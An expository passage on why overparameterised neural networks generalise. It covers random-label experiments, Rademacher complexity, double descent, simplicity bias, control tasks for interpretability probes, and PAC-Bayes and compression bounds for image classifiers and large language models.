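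Regularisers did not reliably prevent the networks from fitting random labels. With dropout and weight decay on, the ImageNet network still matched 91 per cent of the random labels, though AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit random labels on CIFAR10. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for good predictions. With the true ImageNet labels, removing all regularisers lowered accuracy by a large margin, 18 points, but the network was still right 60 per cent of the time among 1,000 classes, so it had clearly found a pattern without them.

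### Matching coin tosses

Unlike the VC dimension, *Rademacher complexity* measures capacity on the examples that a learner actually has. Write +1 for tasty and −1 for bad, and let a coin toss σ_i label each of the traveller's n papayas. The match between a rule h and the tosses is the average of σ_i h(x_i). It is 1 if the rule agrees with every toss, 0 if it agrees with half of them and −1 if it agrees with none. The Rademacher complexity is the best match that any rule in the class achieves, averaged over all the ways the tosses can fall:

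R(H) = E_σ [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σ_i h(x_i) ].

A class with only one rule has R = 0, because a single rule agrees with half of the tosses on average. If four papayas sit at the corners of a square, straight lines can match 14 of the 16 labellings perfectly. In the other two, the best line gets three papayas right and one wrong, a match of 0.5. So R = (14 × 1 + 2 × 0.5)/16, or about 0.94. With 1,000 papayas, lines can produce only about a million labellings, so by a standard inequality R is at most about 0.17.

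This number goes directly into a generalisation bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class satisfies

true error ≤ training error + R(H) + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

If a class can always match the tosses perfectly, R is 1, and the right-hand side exceeds 1 even for a rule with no training errors. The bound is then vacuous however many examples there are. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the upper bound on the error is 102 per cent.

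Training on random labels gives an estimate of R. The best rule in the class matches the labels at least as well as the rule that training finds, so zero training error on a random labelling means the best match was 1. Fitting one labelling does not prove that the networks can fit every labelling, but if they failed on a large share of labellings, they would probably have failed on a random one. The definition of R above is for two classes and CIFAR10 has ten, but Zhang and colleagues note that the same results hold for two-class versions and conclude that R is close to 1.

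### Why the measure must depend on the labels

Training can reach a large part of the class of functions that a network's design allows. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, call the size of the reachable part the *effective capacity*. If it were small, the usual bounds might apply. But the same procedure that found good rules for the photographs also found rules for the random labels, so the reachable part is large enough to fit almost anything.

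The experiment also rules out explanations based only on the design of the network, the training procedure and the number of examples. These were the same for the true and random labels, so any limit they place on the gap between training error and true error must be the same for both. The gap on random labels was about 90 percentage points, so the limit must allow a gap of that size on true labels too. This includes limits based on *uniform stability*, which restricts how much replacing one training example can change a prediction, whatever the labels are. An explanation of why the networks succeed on real photographs has to use some fact about the labels or about the particular rule that training found for them.

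### What the experiment refutes

If a class can fit only a few labellings and one of its rules fits the data, coincidence is still an unlikely explanation. The networks can fit many labellings, so their zero training error on the true labels was not evidence of a pattern. Evidence of a pattern came from their performance on the 10,000 test photographs. For one rule fixed in advance, that many examples give a margin of 1.6 percentage points with 99 per cent confidence, so the small Inception's true error was between about 12.6 and 15.9 per cent.

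The experiment refutes a different belief, that a rule which fits perfectly and comes from a large class will predict badly. Statisticians commonly taught this as a rule of thumb, but it is not part of the theorems, which only give the conditions under which a guarantee covers every source. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, nevertheless think that the experiment made the theory less valuable, because its advice to keep classes small, or to penalise large ones, cannot explain why methods that ignore it succeed.

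A perfect fit to the training data that does no harm to predictions on new examples is called *benign interpolation*. If one label in ten is wrong by chance, no rule can have a true error below 10 per cent. A rule with no training errors therefore has a gap of at least 10 percentage points between its training error and its true error, however many examples are collected. The usual bounds cannot hold for such a rule, because they keep the two errors close together.

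Marcu and Prügel-Bennett (2019), in *Rethinking Generalisation*, suggest asking what share of the rules that fit the data are bad, whereas the union bound limits the chance that *any* bad rule fits. Suppose that for every rule with a true error of 1 per cent, a class contains a million rules with a true error of 50 per cent. A good rule fits 100 examples with probability 0.99^100, about 37 per cent, and a bad one with probability 0.5^100, about 1 in 10^30. Almost every rule that fits will therefore be good, however large the class is. Some bad rules may fit too, but a learner with no tendency to pick them will rarely do so. If the labels are random, all the rules are equally bad, including the one the learner picks.

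This removes the paradox but requires an assumption about the proportion of good rules. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett say that this proportion is hard to work out in general. It also depends on the problem as well as on the class. In the class of all rules on the traveller's 100 combinations of grades, bad rules outnumber good ones so heavily that most rules that fit a small sample are useless.

### The reception

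The paper reporting the experiment won a best-paper award at a leading machine learning conference in 2017. *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, describes researchers as cautiously optimistic just before the experiment was published. They expected to find a measure by which trained networks counted as simple, and to derive useful bounds from it. The post treats the experiment as the end of that hope, while acknowledging that no single paper kills a field.

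Some researchers then tried bounds that depend on the trained network, for example on the size of its weights. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that many such bounds can grow as the training set grows, when a good bound should shrink. They also constructed examples in which the usual kind of bound fails even for the narrowest useful class, which contains only the low-error rules that training returns.

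In one example, a small part of each input determines its label, and a much larger part is random noise. The trained rule gives weight to both. If we reverse the noise in every training example, the rule gets all of them wrong, although the reversed examples were just as probable as the originals. So each good rule has an ordinary-looking sample on which it fails completely. Because the bound has to cover every rule on a typical sample, it must allow a gap of nearly 100 per cent. *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, a sequel to the Alignment Forum post, calls this the final blow to deep learning theory. Within days, the same author wrote more hopefully about research on infinitely wide networks in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*.

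Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that nothing needed rethinking. Some older bounds assign a weight to each rule in advance, much as structural risk minimisation does for each class, and they do not penalise a class merely because it could fit noise. Such bounds have since produced informative limits for very large networks. Wilson also reproduces the supposedly strange behaviour without a network. He fits a polynomial of degree 150 and penalises higher powers more heavily. The polynomial follows simple data smoothly, but it can also pass through pure noise exactly. He calls this kind of preference a *soft inductive bias*, because the learner favours some rules but keeps all of them available.

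### Double descent in a linear example

According to the usual picture, test error falls as a class grows, then rises as the class begins to fit noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues found that with several methods, test error falls again if the class keeps growing past the size at which it can fit the training data perfectly. They called this *double descent*. The pattern had appeared before, and *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) mentions a 1989 paper on linear regression as possibly its first demonstration.

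A linear example shows how this can happen. Suppose the traveller wants to predict a sweetness score instead of a yes-or-no label. A laboratory can take 200 unrelated measurements of each papaya, all scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Sweetness is a weighted sum of these measurements plus a little random variation. The first five measurements contribute 0.30 to the variance of sweetness, the other 195 contribute 0.70 in equal shares, and the random variation adds 0.05.

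She has n = 100 papayas and uses only the first p measurements. She chooses the weights that give the smallest squared error on her papayas. If many sets of weights fit perfectly, she takes the set with the smallest sum of squares, known as the least-norm solution. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019) analyses a setting of this kind. Let B be the variance due to the measurements she uses, and let S be everything else, which means the measurements she leaves out plus the random part. If the measurements follow bell curves, her average squared error on new papayas is

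S × (1 + p/(n − p − 1)) when p is at most n − 2, and

B × (1 − n/p) + S × (1 + n/(p − n − 1)) when p is at least n + 2.

| Measurements used | Average error on her 100 papayas | Average error on new papayas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.19 |
| 90 | 0.04 | 4.89 |
| 98 | 0.01 | 41.2 |
| 102 | 0 | 40.6 |
| 110 | 0 | 4.58 |
| 150 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.60 |

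The first five measurements lower her error on new papayas. After that, each new one explains little and gives her another way to fit noise, so the error climbs. With exactly 100 measurements, only one set of weights fits her papayas perfectly. Those weights usually have to be enormous to absorb the noise and the effects of the measurements she left out, and the average error is infinite. With more measurements, many sets of weights fit perfectly. The smallest weights spread the noise thinly over all the measurements, where it does little harm to predictions. With all 200, her error is lower than it was at five, even though she has fitted the noise exactly.

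Her perfect fit is no evidence of a pattern, since 100 or more measurements could have matched any 100 scores. She predicts well because small weights spread over many measurements happen to describe how sweetness works on this island. Suppose instead that the laboratory offers 10,000 measurements and the first five account for all of the non-random variance. The formula's error is 0.05 with those five measurements and 1.04 with all 10,000. The larger error is almost the same as using no measurements, because the least-norm solution spreads the weight over thousands of irrelevant ones. *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (2019) reports a similar contrast between an example where the least-norm solution predicts well and one where it predicts extremely poorly.

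Zhang and colleagues showed that in linear models, stochastic gradient descent started from zero finds the smallest weights that fit the data perfectly, without any explicit penalty on large weights. Each step adds a multiple of a training example to the weights, so the final weights are a combination of the examples, and only one such combination fits perfectly. They tried the method on MNIST's handwritten digits, using a fixed formula to compare images and no regulariser, and got a test error of 1.2 per cent.

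However, small weights did not reliably indicate good predictions. Preprocessing the digits with a filter raised the size of the weights from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error to 0.6 per cent.

Whether a second descent appears also depends on how one measures the size of the class. *A U-turn on Double Descent* argues that, for several of the methods Belkin and colleagues studied, the curve returns to the traditional U shape when one counts an effective number of parameters instead of the raw number. The paper does not cover deep networks. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) notes that researchers have observed a second descent in deep networks too, and attributes it to a well-chosen preference among the rules that fit the data.

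### Do networks prefer simple rules?

A popular idea is that neural networks are biased toward simple rules. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this by separately varying the strength of the bias and the complexity of the rule to be learned.

Each input consists of seven yes-or-no facts, so there are 128 possible inputs and 2^128 possible rules, about 3 × 10^38. A rule's complexity was measured by writing its 128 answers as a string of 0s and 1s and seeing how far a standard compression method could shorten it, since repetitive strings compress well. This measure stands in for the string's Kolmogorov complexity, which no general method can compute.

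Mingard and colleagues first looked at networks before training. They gave a ten-layer network random weights 100 million times and recorded which rule it expressed each time. Simple rules appeared far more often than complex ones. Others had found the same preference but could not change it much, so they could not tell whether it explained why networks predict well. Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference by using networks whose units apply an S-shaped curve called tanh and drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution. They compared a standard deviation of 1, which gives a strong preference, with one of 8.

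The researchers trained each network on 64 of the inputs until it made no mistakes, tested it on the other 64, and repeated this from 1,000 random starts. A learner that picked at random from the 2^64 rules that fit any such training set predicted no better than a coin toss. When the target rule was simple, the network with a strong preference for simple rules made far fewer errors than the one with a weak preference. When the target was very complex, both did poorly. The network with the strong preference usually learned a rule simpler than the target, while the other usually learned a more complex one.

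Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the network with the wider starting weights, which had the weaker preference for simple rules, made the simplest rules about 10^25 times as probable as the average rule. But there are so many complex rules that a slightly weak preference can't offset their number. As a rough calculation, suppose there are about 2^K rules with a complexity of K bits, and a rule unrelated to the target fits the 64 examples with probability 2^−64. Then about 2^(K−64) unrelated rules of complexity K fit by luck.

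If each extra bit halves a rule's weight, the lucky rules at each level of complexity have a total weight of 2^−64, and those at all 128 levels together have 2^−57. A target of 30 bits has a weight of 2^−30, more than 100 million times their combined weight. If a rule's weight instead halves with every two extra bits, the target has a weight of 2^−15, while the lucky rules of 128 bits alone have a total weight of 1, more than 30,000 times the target's.

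Mingard and colleagues also limited the class directly, by discarding any rule whose complexity exceeded a cap. They gave each learner 100 examples. As they raised the cap, the error of the learner that picked at random grew in proportion, as expected from the finite-class formula. Once the cap passed the complexity of the target, enlarging the class further hardly changed the error of the network with the strong preference.

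The results for images were similar but less complete. Networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR10 photographs made more mistakes when their starting weights came from a wider distribution. The strong preference had less of an advantage when a quarter or half of the digits had corrupted labels, which makes the target more complex. Mingard and colleagues could not carry out the full calculation for images or make the preference much stronger than usual. They were also asking why large networks generalise at all, and they leave open why one design does better than another.

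*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeats the random-label test on three kinds of network and examines the tables of weights that connect their inner layers. These tables have low rank when the labels are true, meaning that a few patterns of weights account for most of what a layer does, and much higher rank when the labels are random. The same network design can therefore hold measurably different kinds of rules, depending on whether the labels follow a pattern.

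### The missing theorem

Sterkenburg and colleagues object to explanations that appeal to a network's preference for simplicity as if it were Occam's razor. They know of no theorem about the simplicity of a single rule that is comparable to the classical theorems about the capacity of a class.

The preference for simple functions stopped helping when Mingard and colleagues made the target very complex, as expected from the no-free-lunch results. The explanation therefore also needs a claim about the data, and Mingard and colleagues credit the success of networks to structured data together with this preference.

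It is less clear why the data should have the right structure. Sterkenburg and colleagues find the suggestion that the world is simple too general to explain much. They give more credit to how scientists collect and classify data, which makes simple patterns available. Another option is to look for the structure in one field at a time. Robert Batterman and James Woodward, for example, argue that the statistical regularities of photographs suit deep networks. This approach gives up the generality of the classical theorems, and a preference for simplicity may not help in some fields. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work by Damien Teney and others, who found that the usual bias toward simplicity suits image classification but not data in tables.

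### Random labels as a check on interpretations

Researchers also use random labels to check claims about what a trained network represents. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from a network's internal states. A probe's success can be evidence that the network represents the property, but a probe with a large capacity might learn the property itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

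In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a *control task* to tell these cases apart. They gave every word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising the label of each word. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, with parts of speech as the real task.

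| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One inner layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one can also learn nearly any labels, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. The comparison also changed which layer looked better. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate than one on the first, at 96.6 per cent, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4 points.

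Tiago Pimentel and colleagues disagreed in 2020 with the advice to prefer restricted probes. They argued that to find out how much information a network's states contain about a property, one should use the most accurate probe available, because a weaker one underestimates the amount. They added that the states cannot contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. On this view, a probe can show at most how accessible the network makes the information, and the answer depends on which probes one counts as simple. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed a compromise in the same year. They measured how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the network's states, so anything a probe memorises adds to the total.

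The same problem affects the more ambitious claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. Suppose a language model has to complete "When Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed a book to". An algorithm could output the name that occurs only once. To test whether the model works this way, researchers look for a map between its internal states and the algorithm's variables. They then replace part of the model's state with the corresponding part of its state on another sentence, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Most studies use linear maps, although causal abstraction, the definition of a match, does not require them.

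In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues, including Pimentel, dropped the restriction and proved, under assumptions they consider reasonable, that *any* network can match *any* algorithm if the map may be arbitrarily complex. Different inputs usually produce different internal states, so a sufficiently complex map can work out the input from the state and calculate whatever value the algorithm would have had. The map then does the computation attributed to the network. They confirmed this on untrained language models with random weights, which could not do the name task. With complex maps, the predictions about swapped states were right 100 per cent of the time.

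A perfect match found in this way is like a perfect fit by a class that can produce every labelling. Sutter and colleagues argue that causal abstraction is informative only when combined with an assumption about how networks store information, such as that they store it linearly, and they see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. In the same year, Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard argued that the question of which computations a network implements is best explored through generalisation and prediction. By that standard, a map is credible if it also predicts the network's behaviour on kinds of input that were not used to fit it.

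## Bounds computed for trained networks and language models

The ordinary bounds are vacuous for the function classes that contain the networks that fitted random labels. Those bounds treat all the rules in a class alike, as if the learner had no idea before training which ones she was likely to end up with. The argument about coincidence requires only that the total chance of a misleading sample stay small, so a learner may divide that chance unequally among the rules if she does so before seeing the data.

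### Sharing out the failure probability

Structural risk minimisation divides the chance among classes, and here each rule is a class of its own. Suppose the learner gives every rule a weight p, and the weights add up to at most 1. If δ is the total probability of a misleading sample that she will accept, a rule of weight p gets the share pδ. For a rule fixed in advance, the probability that its true error exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to pδ gives each rule its own margin:

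ε = √((ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

By the union bound, all the margins hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. A rule with a large weight has a small margin, no matter how many other rules the class contains.

Description lengths are a convenient source of weights. A rule of K bits gets the weight 2^−K. These weights add up to at most 1 if no rule's string is the beginning of another rule's string. To see why, imagine tossing a coin to write 0s and 1s until they spell out a rule. A particular string of K bits comes up with probability 2^−K, and no sequence of tosses can spell two rules, so the probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. The learner can make any language satisfy the condition by putting a code for each string's length in front of it, which costs about 27 extra bits for a string of 10,000. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

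true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The small Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained on 50,000 photographs has about 1.6 million parameters. At 32 bits each, it takes about 53 million bits to write down, and with δ = 0.05 the margin is about 19, or 1,900 percentage points. If a network that does the same job could be described in 10,000 bits, the margin would be 0.26. The margin is below 1 only for descriptions shorter than about 144,000 bits, which is less than a tenth of a bit for each original parameter.

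A network that has fitted random labels almost certainly has no short description, whatever compression method is used. The 50,000 labels, each one of ten classes, contain about 166,000 bits. Anyone who has the photographs can use the network to reproduce the labels, so a short description of the network would also be a short description of the labels. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, show by counting short strings that the chance of compressing random labels by c bits is less than 2^(1−c). A rule that fits them all therefore almost certainly needs nearly 166,000 bits, which makes the margin about 1.07. So if a network fits its training labels and has a short description, the labels were almost certainly not random.

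### A spread of rules

The weights of a network are real numbers, and an exact real number can take infinitely many digits to write down. But a trained network usually works almost as well if its weights change slightly, so an approximate description should be enough. *PAC-Bayes bounds*, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, make this precise. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".)

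The learner chooses a probability distribution Q over rules instead of a single rule, and draws a fresh rule from Q for each prediction. Before seeing the data she fixes another distribution, P, which plays the part of the weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

average true error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n).

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over rules h drawn from Q. If Q contains a single rule, this is ln(1/P(h)), the same as before. Suppose P is spread evenly over a million rules. The divergence is ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8 if Q contains just one of them, but only ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 if Q is spread evenly over 1,000 of them, because the learner does not have to specify which of the thousand she means.

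Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used this to compute the first error bounds below 100 per cent for trained networks with many more parameters than examples. They trained networks on 55,000 handwritten digits to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. For Q, they replaced each weight with a bell curve centred on its trained value, and for P they used bell curves centred on the random starting weights. They then adjusted the centres and widths of the curves in Q to make the bound as low as possible. Where a weight hardly affected the predictions, they could widen its curve to reduce the KL term.

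| Network | Parameters | Test error, original | Test error, randomised | Bound, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One inner layer of 600 units | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Two inner layers of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| One inner layer of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | vacuous |

For the first network, KL is 5,144 and the average training error is 2.8 per cent, so the formula above would give a bound of about 24 per cent. Dziugaite and Roy used a sharper version that accounts for low error rates varying less from sample to sample. Even so, their bounds are five to seven times the measured error. The second network has five times as many parameters as the first, but its bound is only about 6 percentage points higher. Dziugaite and Roy's best upper estimates of the networks' VC dimensions run from 26 million to 187 million, too large to give a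 useful bound with 55,000 examples.

### Compressing image classifiers

Other researchers returned to single rules and tried to describe each one in as few bits as possible. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) was the first to do this for a network of practical size. Its bound on the error rate for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, was 96.5 per cent, compared with 99.9 per cent for guessing. The paper calls its bounds "far from tight".

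In 2022 Lotfi and colleagues got much better bounds by making the network easy to describe during training. They drew random starting weights and a large random matrix from a seed, a short number that lets anybody regenerate both. Training adjusted only a few thousand numbers, which the matrix turned into changes to all the weights. For CIFAR10 they used 3,500 numbers and rounded each to one of seven levels, so the numbers take about 9,800 bits to write down.

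| Data | Description of the network | Bound | Error of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | about 3,100 bits | 11.6% | 90% |
| FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) | about 6,600 bits | 32.8% | 90% |
| CIFAR10 | about 9,800 bits | 58.2% | 90% |
| CIFAR100 (100 classes) | about 34,000 bits | 94.6% | 99% |

They tried several learning rates, sizes and rounding schemes for each data set and kept the best. Ignoring this search would invalidate the bound, so they include the choice in the description. Picking one of eight combinations listed in advance adds three bits to the description. Nobody could make the same correction for Titius's formula, because we don't know how many formulas people had tried.

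On CIFAR10, a description of 9,800 bits adds a margin of about 26 percentage points to the training error, so a bound of 58.2 per cent means that the compressed network got roughly a third of its training photographs wrong. The ordinary small Inception fitted all of its training photographs and got 14 per cent of new ones wrong. The bound is therefore loose, and it applies to a much worse network than the one people wanted to explain.

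### Text, whose words depend on one another

A language model predicts the next token, and its loss on that token is log₂(1/q) bits, where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 15.62 bits, so a bound above that is vacuous. The formulas require a loss with a limited range, but the loss grows without limit as q approaches zero. Researchers limit the range by mixing a small share of uniform guessing into the model's predictions. The formulas multiply the margin by the size of the remaining range.

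Tokens are also not independent. For example, "York" is much more likely after "New". In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by counting each document as one example, since documents can be drawn independently. This leaves far fewer examples, so the model's description must be extremely short for the bound to be useful. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters using a more elaborate version of the 2022 method.

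| Version of the model | Bound, bits per token | Measured on new text, bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| Original | 70.76 | 4.35 |

The bound for the compressed model is only 1.6 bits above its measured loss of 10.53 bits. But that loss corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 1 in 1,500, compared with about 1 in 20 for the original model, and the compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text. When Lotfi and colleagues repeated the calculation for models of up to 849 million parameters, the bounds improved slightly, to about 12.0 bits.

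Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, count every token as a data point. A gambler in a fair game may choose each stake by looking at the earlier rounds, so her gains are not independent, but her expected gain in each round is zero whatever has happened before. Her running total is called a *martingale*, and Kazuoki Azuma's inequality limits how far it is likely to stray from zero, much as Hoeffding's does for independent examples. For a model fixed in advance, the expected loss on the next token given the preceding text, minus the actual loss, is like the gambler's gain, because its expected value is zero whatever the preceding text. The union bound then works as before, with n equal to the number of tokens.

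With so many more examples, the bounds remain useful even for models with much longer descriptions. The researchers therefore no longer had to train special models and could round the weights of published ones.

| Model | Parameters | Bound, bits per token | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 7 billion | 4.28 | 14.97 |
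| LLaMA2-70B | 70 billion | 6.39 | 14.97 |

The LLaMA2 figures use weights rounded to 2 bits and a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model then takes 14 billion bits, so the square root in the formula is 0.064. For the 70-billion-parameter model it is 0.20. If the losses have a range of 18 bits, the bounds are about 1.1 and 3.6 bits per token above the models' losses on the text. The larger model fits the text better but has a worse bound because its weights take more bits to store.

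Lotfi and colleagues checked that the bounds reflect more than word frequencies by computing them for Markov chains, which predict each token from a table of what followed the last few tokens. The best chain used one previous token and had a bound of 10.5 bits. The bound rose to 15.3 bits with two tokens of context and 22.4 with four, because the tables grew too long. GPT-2 small's bound of 7.6 bits is well below all of these.

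These token bounds limit the average loss on newly drawn next tokens, but only after passages that already occur in the training text. They would cover a new ending to a sentence from that text but not a new sentence. Lotfi and colleagues argue that a model still cannot do well on redrawn tokens by memorising the text, because many different tokens could follow most passages. They also estimated this average loss for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found that it closely tracked the models' accuracy on other tasks. The restriction matters little in antibody design, where biologists start from a known sequence and consider changing one amino acid. For a model of antibody sequences, Lotfi and colleagues obtained a bound of 1.62 bits per amino acid, compared with 4.86 for random guessing.

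In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) studied why larger models do not have larger gaps between training and test loss. Developers who want the best model for a given amount of computation use about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, whatever the model's size. If the model can be described with 3 or 4 bits per parameter, then C, the length of that description in bits divided by the number of training tokens, is well below 1 and stays the same as models grow. Finzi and colleagues proved a bound on the gap whose main term is proportional to C. The main term of the earlier bound was proportional to the square root of C, which is larger than C when C is below 1.

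They estimate that the bound is typically about 2.6 bits per token above a training loss of about 2.9 bits. Nearly all of the 2.6 bits is slack, because the real gap between training and test loss is tiny when a model reads its training text only about once. But the bound did improve with size on the Pythia models, which start at 70 million parameters, because the losses of larger models varied less from token to token and rounding the weights harmed them less. The largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, was left out because it did not round properly.

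Finzi and colleagues also estimated how much information a model takes from its training text, based on how quickly its loss falls during training. The estimate grew only about as fast as the square root of the number of parameters. If the trend continues, C will shrink as models grow. They say they do not know why the loss curves have this shape.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures a model's size by counting the features active inside it, of which there are tens of thousands, rather than its parameters. For GPT-2 small, the bound was 14.84 bits, which is below the loss from guessing but about twice the training loss of 7.37. The bound needed 200,000 calibration examples and was vacuous with 32,000. For Gemma-2B, which has two billion parameters, the bound was 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for guessing and a training loss of 6.43. *Non-vacuous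 Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers a later stage of training, in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards correct ones.

Choosing a good prompt for a finished model is a much smaller learning problem, but very few examples may be available. Suppose an engineer tests prompts of 20 tokens on 100 examples and gives all possible prompts the same weight. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a prompt takes 312 bits, and the margin is 1.05, which is vacuous. If she chooses her weights so that a sensible prompt takes 3 bits per token, the margin falls to 0.47. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) argues for more informative weights for this reason.

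### From the compressed network to the original

Most of these bounds apply to a network that researchers altered to compute the bound. LLaMA2 still writes good text after its weights are rounded, so the bound on the rounded model comes close to describing the model people use. The compressed CIFAR10 network is much worse than an ordinary one, and a bound on its error does not explain why the ordinary one does well unless the two behave alike.

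Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, turn this condition into a bound. Whenever the original network is wrong and a simpler stand-in is right, the two must disagree. So

true error of the original ≤ true error of the stand-in + probability that they disagree.

A compression or PAC-Bayes bound limits the first term. The second term does not involve the correct labels, so anyone can estimate it from fresh unlabelled examples, which are usually easy to get. The method works for any original network. Bazinet and colleagues applied it to image classifiers and to language models that classify product reviews.

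The compressed network has to match the original closely for its bound to be useful for the original. Suppose a compressed CIFAR10 network misclassifies 32 per cent of photographs and the original misclassifies 14 per cent. The two must then disagree on at least 18 per cent. If the bound on the compressed network's error is 58 per cent, adding the disagreement gives a bound of at least 76 per cent for the original.

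Bazinet and colleagues point out that the original network's complexity does not appear in their bound, so the bound is more like a test than an explanation. But if the two networks agree almost everywhere, the original has in effect learned a short rule with a few exceptions, and it succeeds partly because that rule is short.

### Is the success of deep learning explained?

Andrew Gordon Wilson, who worked on the bounds of Lotfi, Finzi and their colleagues, largely bases his view that generalization did not need rethinking on results like these. The margin in these bounds depends on the weight given to the rule that training finds, and on real data training finds a rule that both fits the data and compresses well.

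The bounds do not reliably identify the better of two networks. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that the 2022 image bounds gave stronger guarantees for smaller networks, although larger ones usually predict better. The 2023 language bounds, which used a different compression method, gave slightly stronger guarantees for larger models. A network's bound depends on how well people have managed to compress it, and nobody can compute the shortest possible description.

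Nagarajan and Kolter's 2019 example raises a more basic problem, because each accurate rule in it fails completely on an ordinary-looking sample with the noise reversed. Most of the rules that training returns would need a margin of nearly 100 percentage points however the learner weighted them, because the sum over rules limits errors in both directions.

Compression can avoid this problem because it changes the rule. If an engineer deletes the weights that respond to noise, the remaining rule is short and accurate, and an ordinary bound can certify it. The original rule agrees with the compressed one on almost all new inputs, so checking their agreement on fresh unlabelled examples would certify the original too. A uniform bound could not do this from the training sample alone.

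In 2023 Michael Gastpar and colleagues proved that if a class is large enough to shatter many more inputs than the learner has examples, no measure computed only from the training examples and the chosen rule can be close to the true error for every source and every learning method. Suppose the learner's rule labels every input from one source correctly. A second source labels its inputs by coin tosses, and there her rule matches the examples she has seen but gets about half of the other inputs wrong. She may have the same examples and the same rule in both cases, so any such measure gives the same number for both. A low number is wrong for the second source, and a high one is far too pessimistic for the first.

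They also found that, for measures that take the learning method into account, a method that learns some sources well cannot have a bound that is tight for all sources.

These results do not rule out a bound that is tight for the photographs or texts people care about. As with the no-free-lunch theorems, though, someone must specify the kinds of source the bound is meant for. A weighting that favours short descriptions does this, giving useful bounds where short rules fit and vacuous ones elsewhere. Wilson can accept this, but his explanation then depends on real data having short rules, which the bounds detect but do not explain.

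Other researchers want a new theory. Sterkenburg cites Mikhail Belkin's call for one and replies that the central ideas of the old theory may well survive in whatever replaces it.

### A class of one rule

A held-out test set limits a network's true error much more easily, because the class then contains a single rule. With 10,000 test examples and 95 per cent confidence, the measured error is within

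√(ln 40 / 20,000) ≈ 0.014

of the true error. It doesn't matter how many parameters the network has or how long it takes to describe. For error rates near zero the margin is even smaller. Dziugaite and Roy give half a percentage point for their original networks, whereas the bounds they computed for the randomised ones were at least 12 points above the measured errors.

Some of the tightest published PAC-Bayes bounds are in effect held-out tests. One way to get a tight bound is to train the network on part of the data, centre the weights P on the result, and apply the bound to the remaining examples. In 2022 Lotfi and colleagues got an error bound of 16.6 per cent on CIFAR10 this way, compared with 58.2 per cent when they fixed P before seeing any data. But the bound was lowest when the network learned nothing from the remaining 10,000 photographs, so those photographs served only as a test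 set. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that bounds of this kind show only that the network already had a low error on held-out data, and do not explain why.

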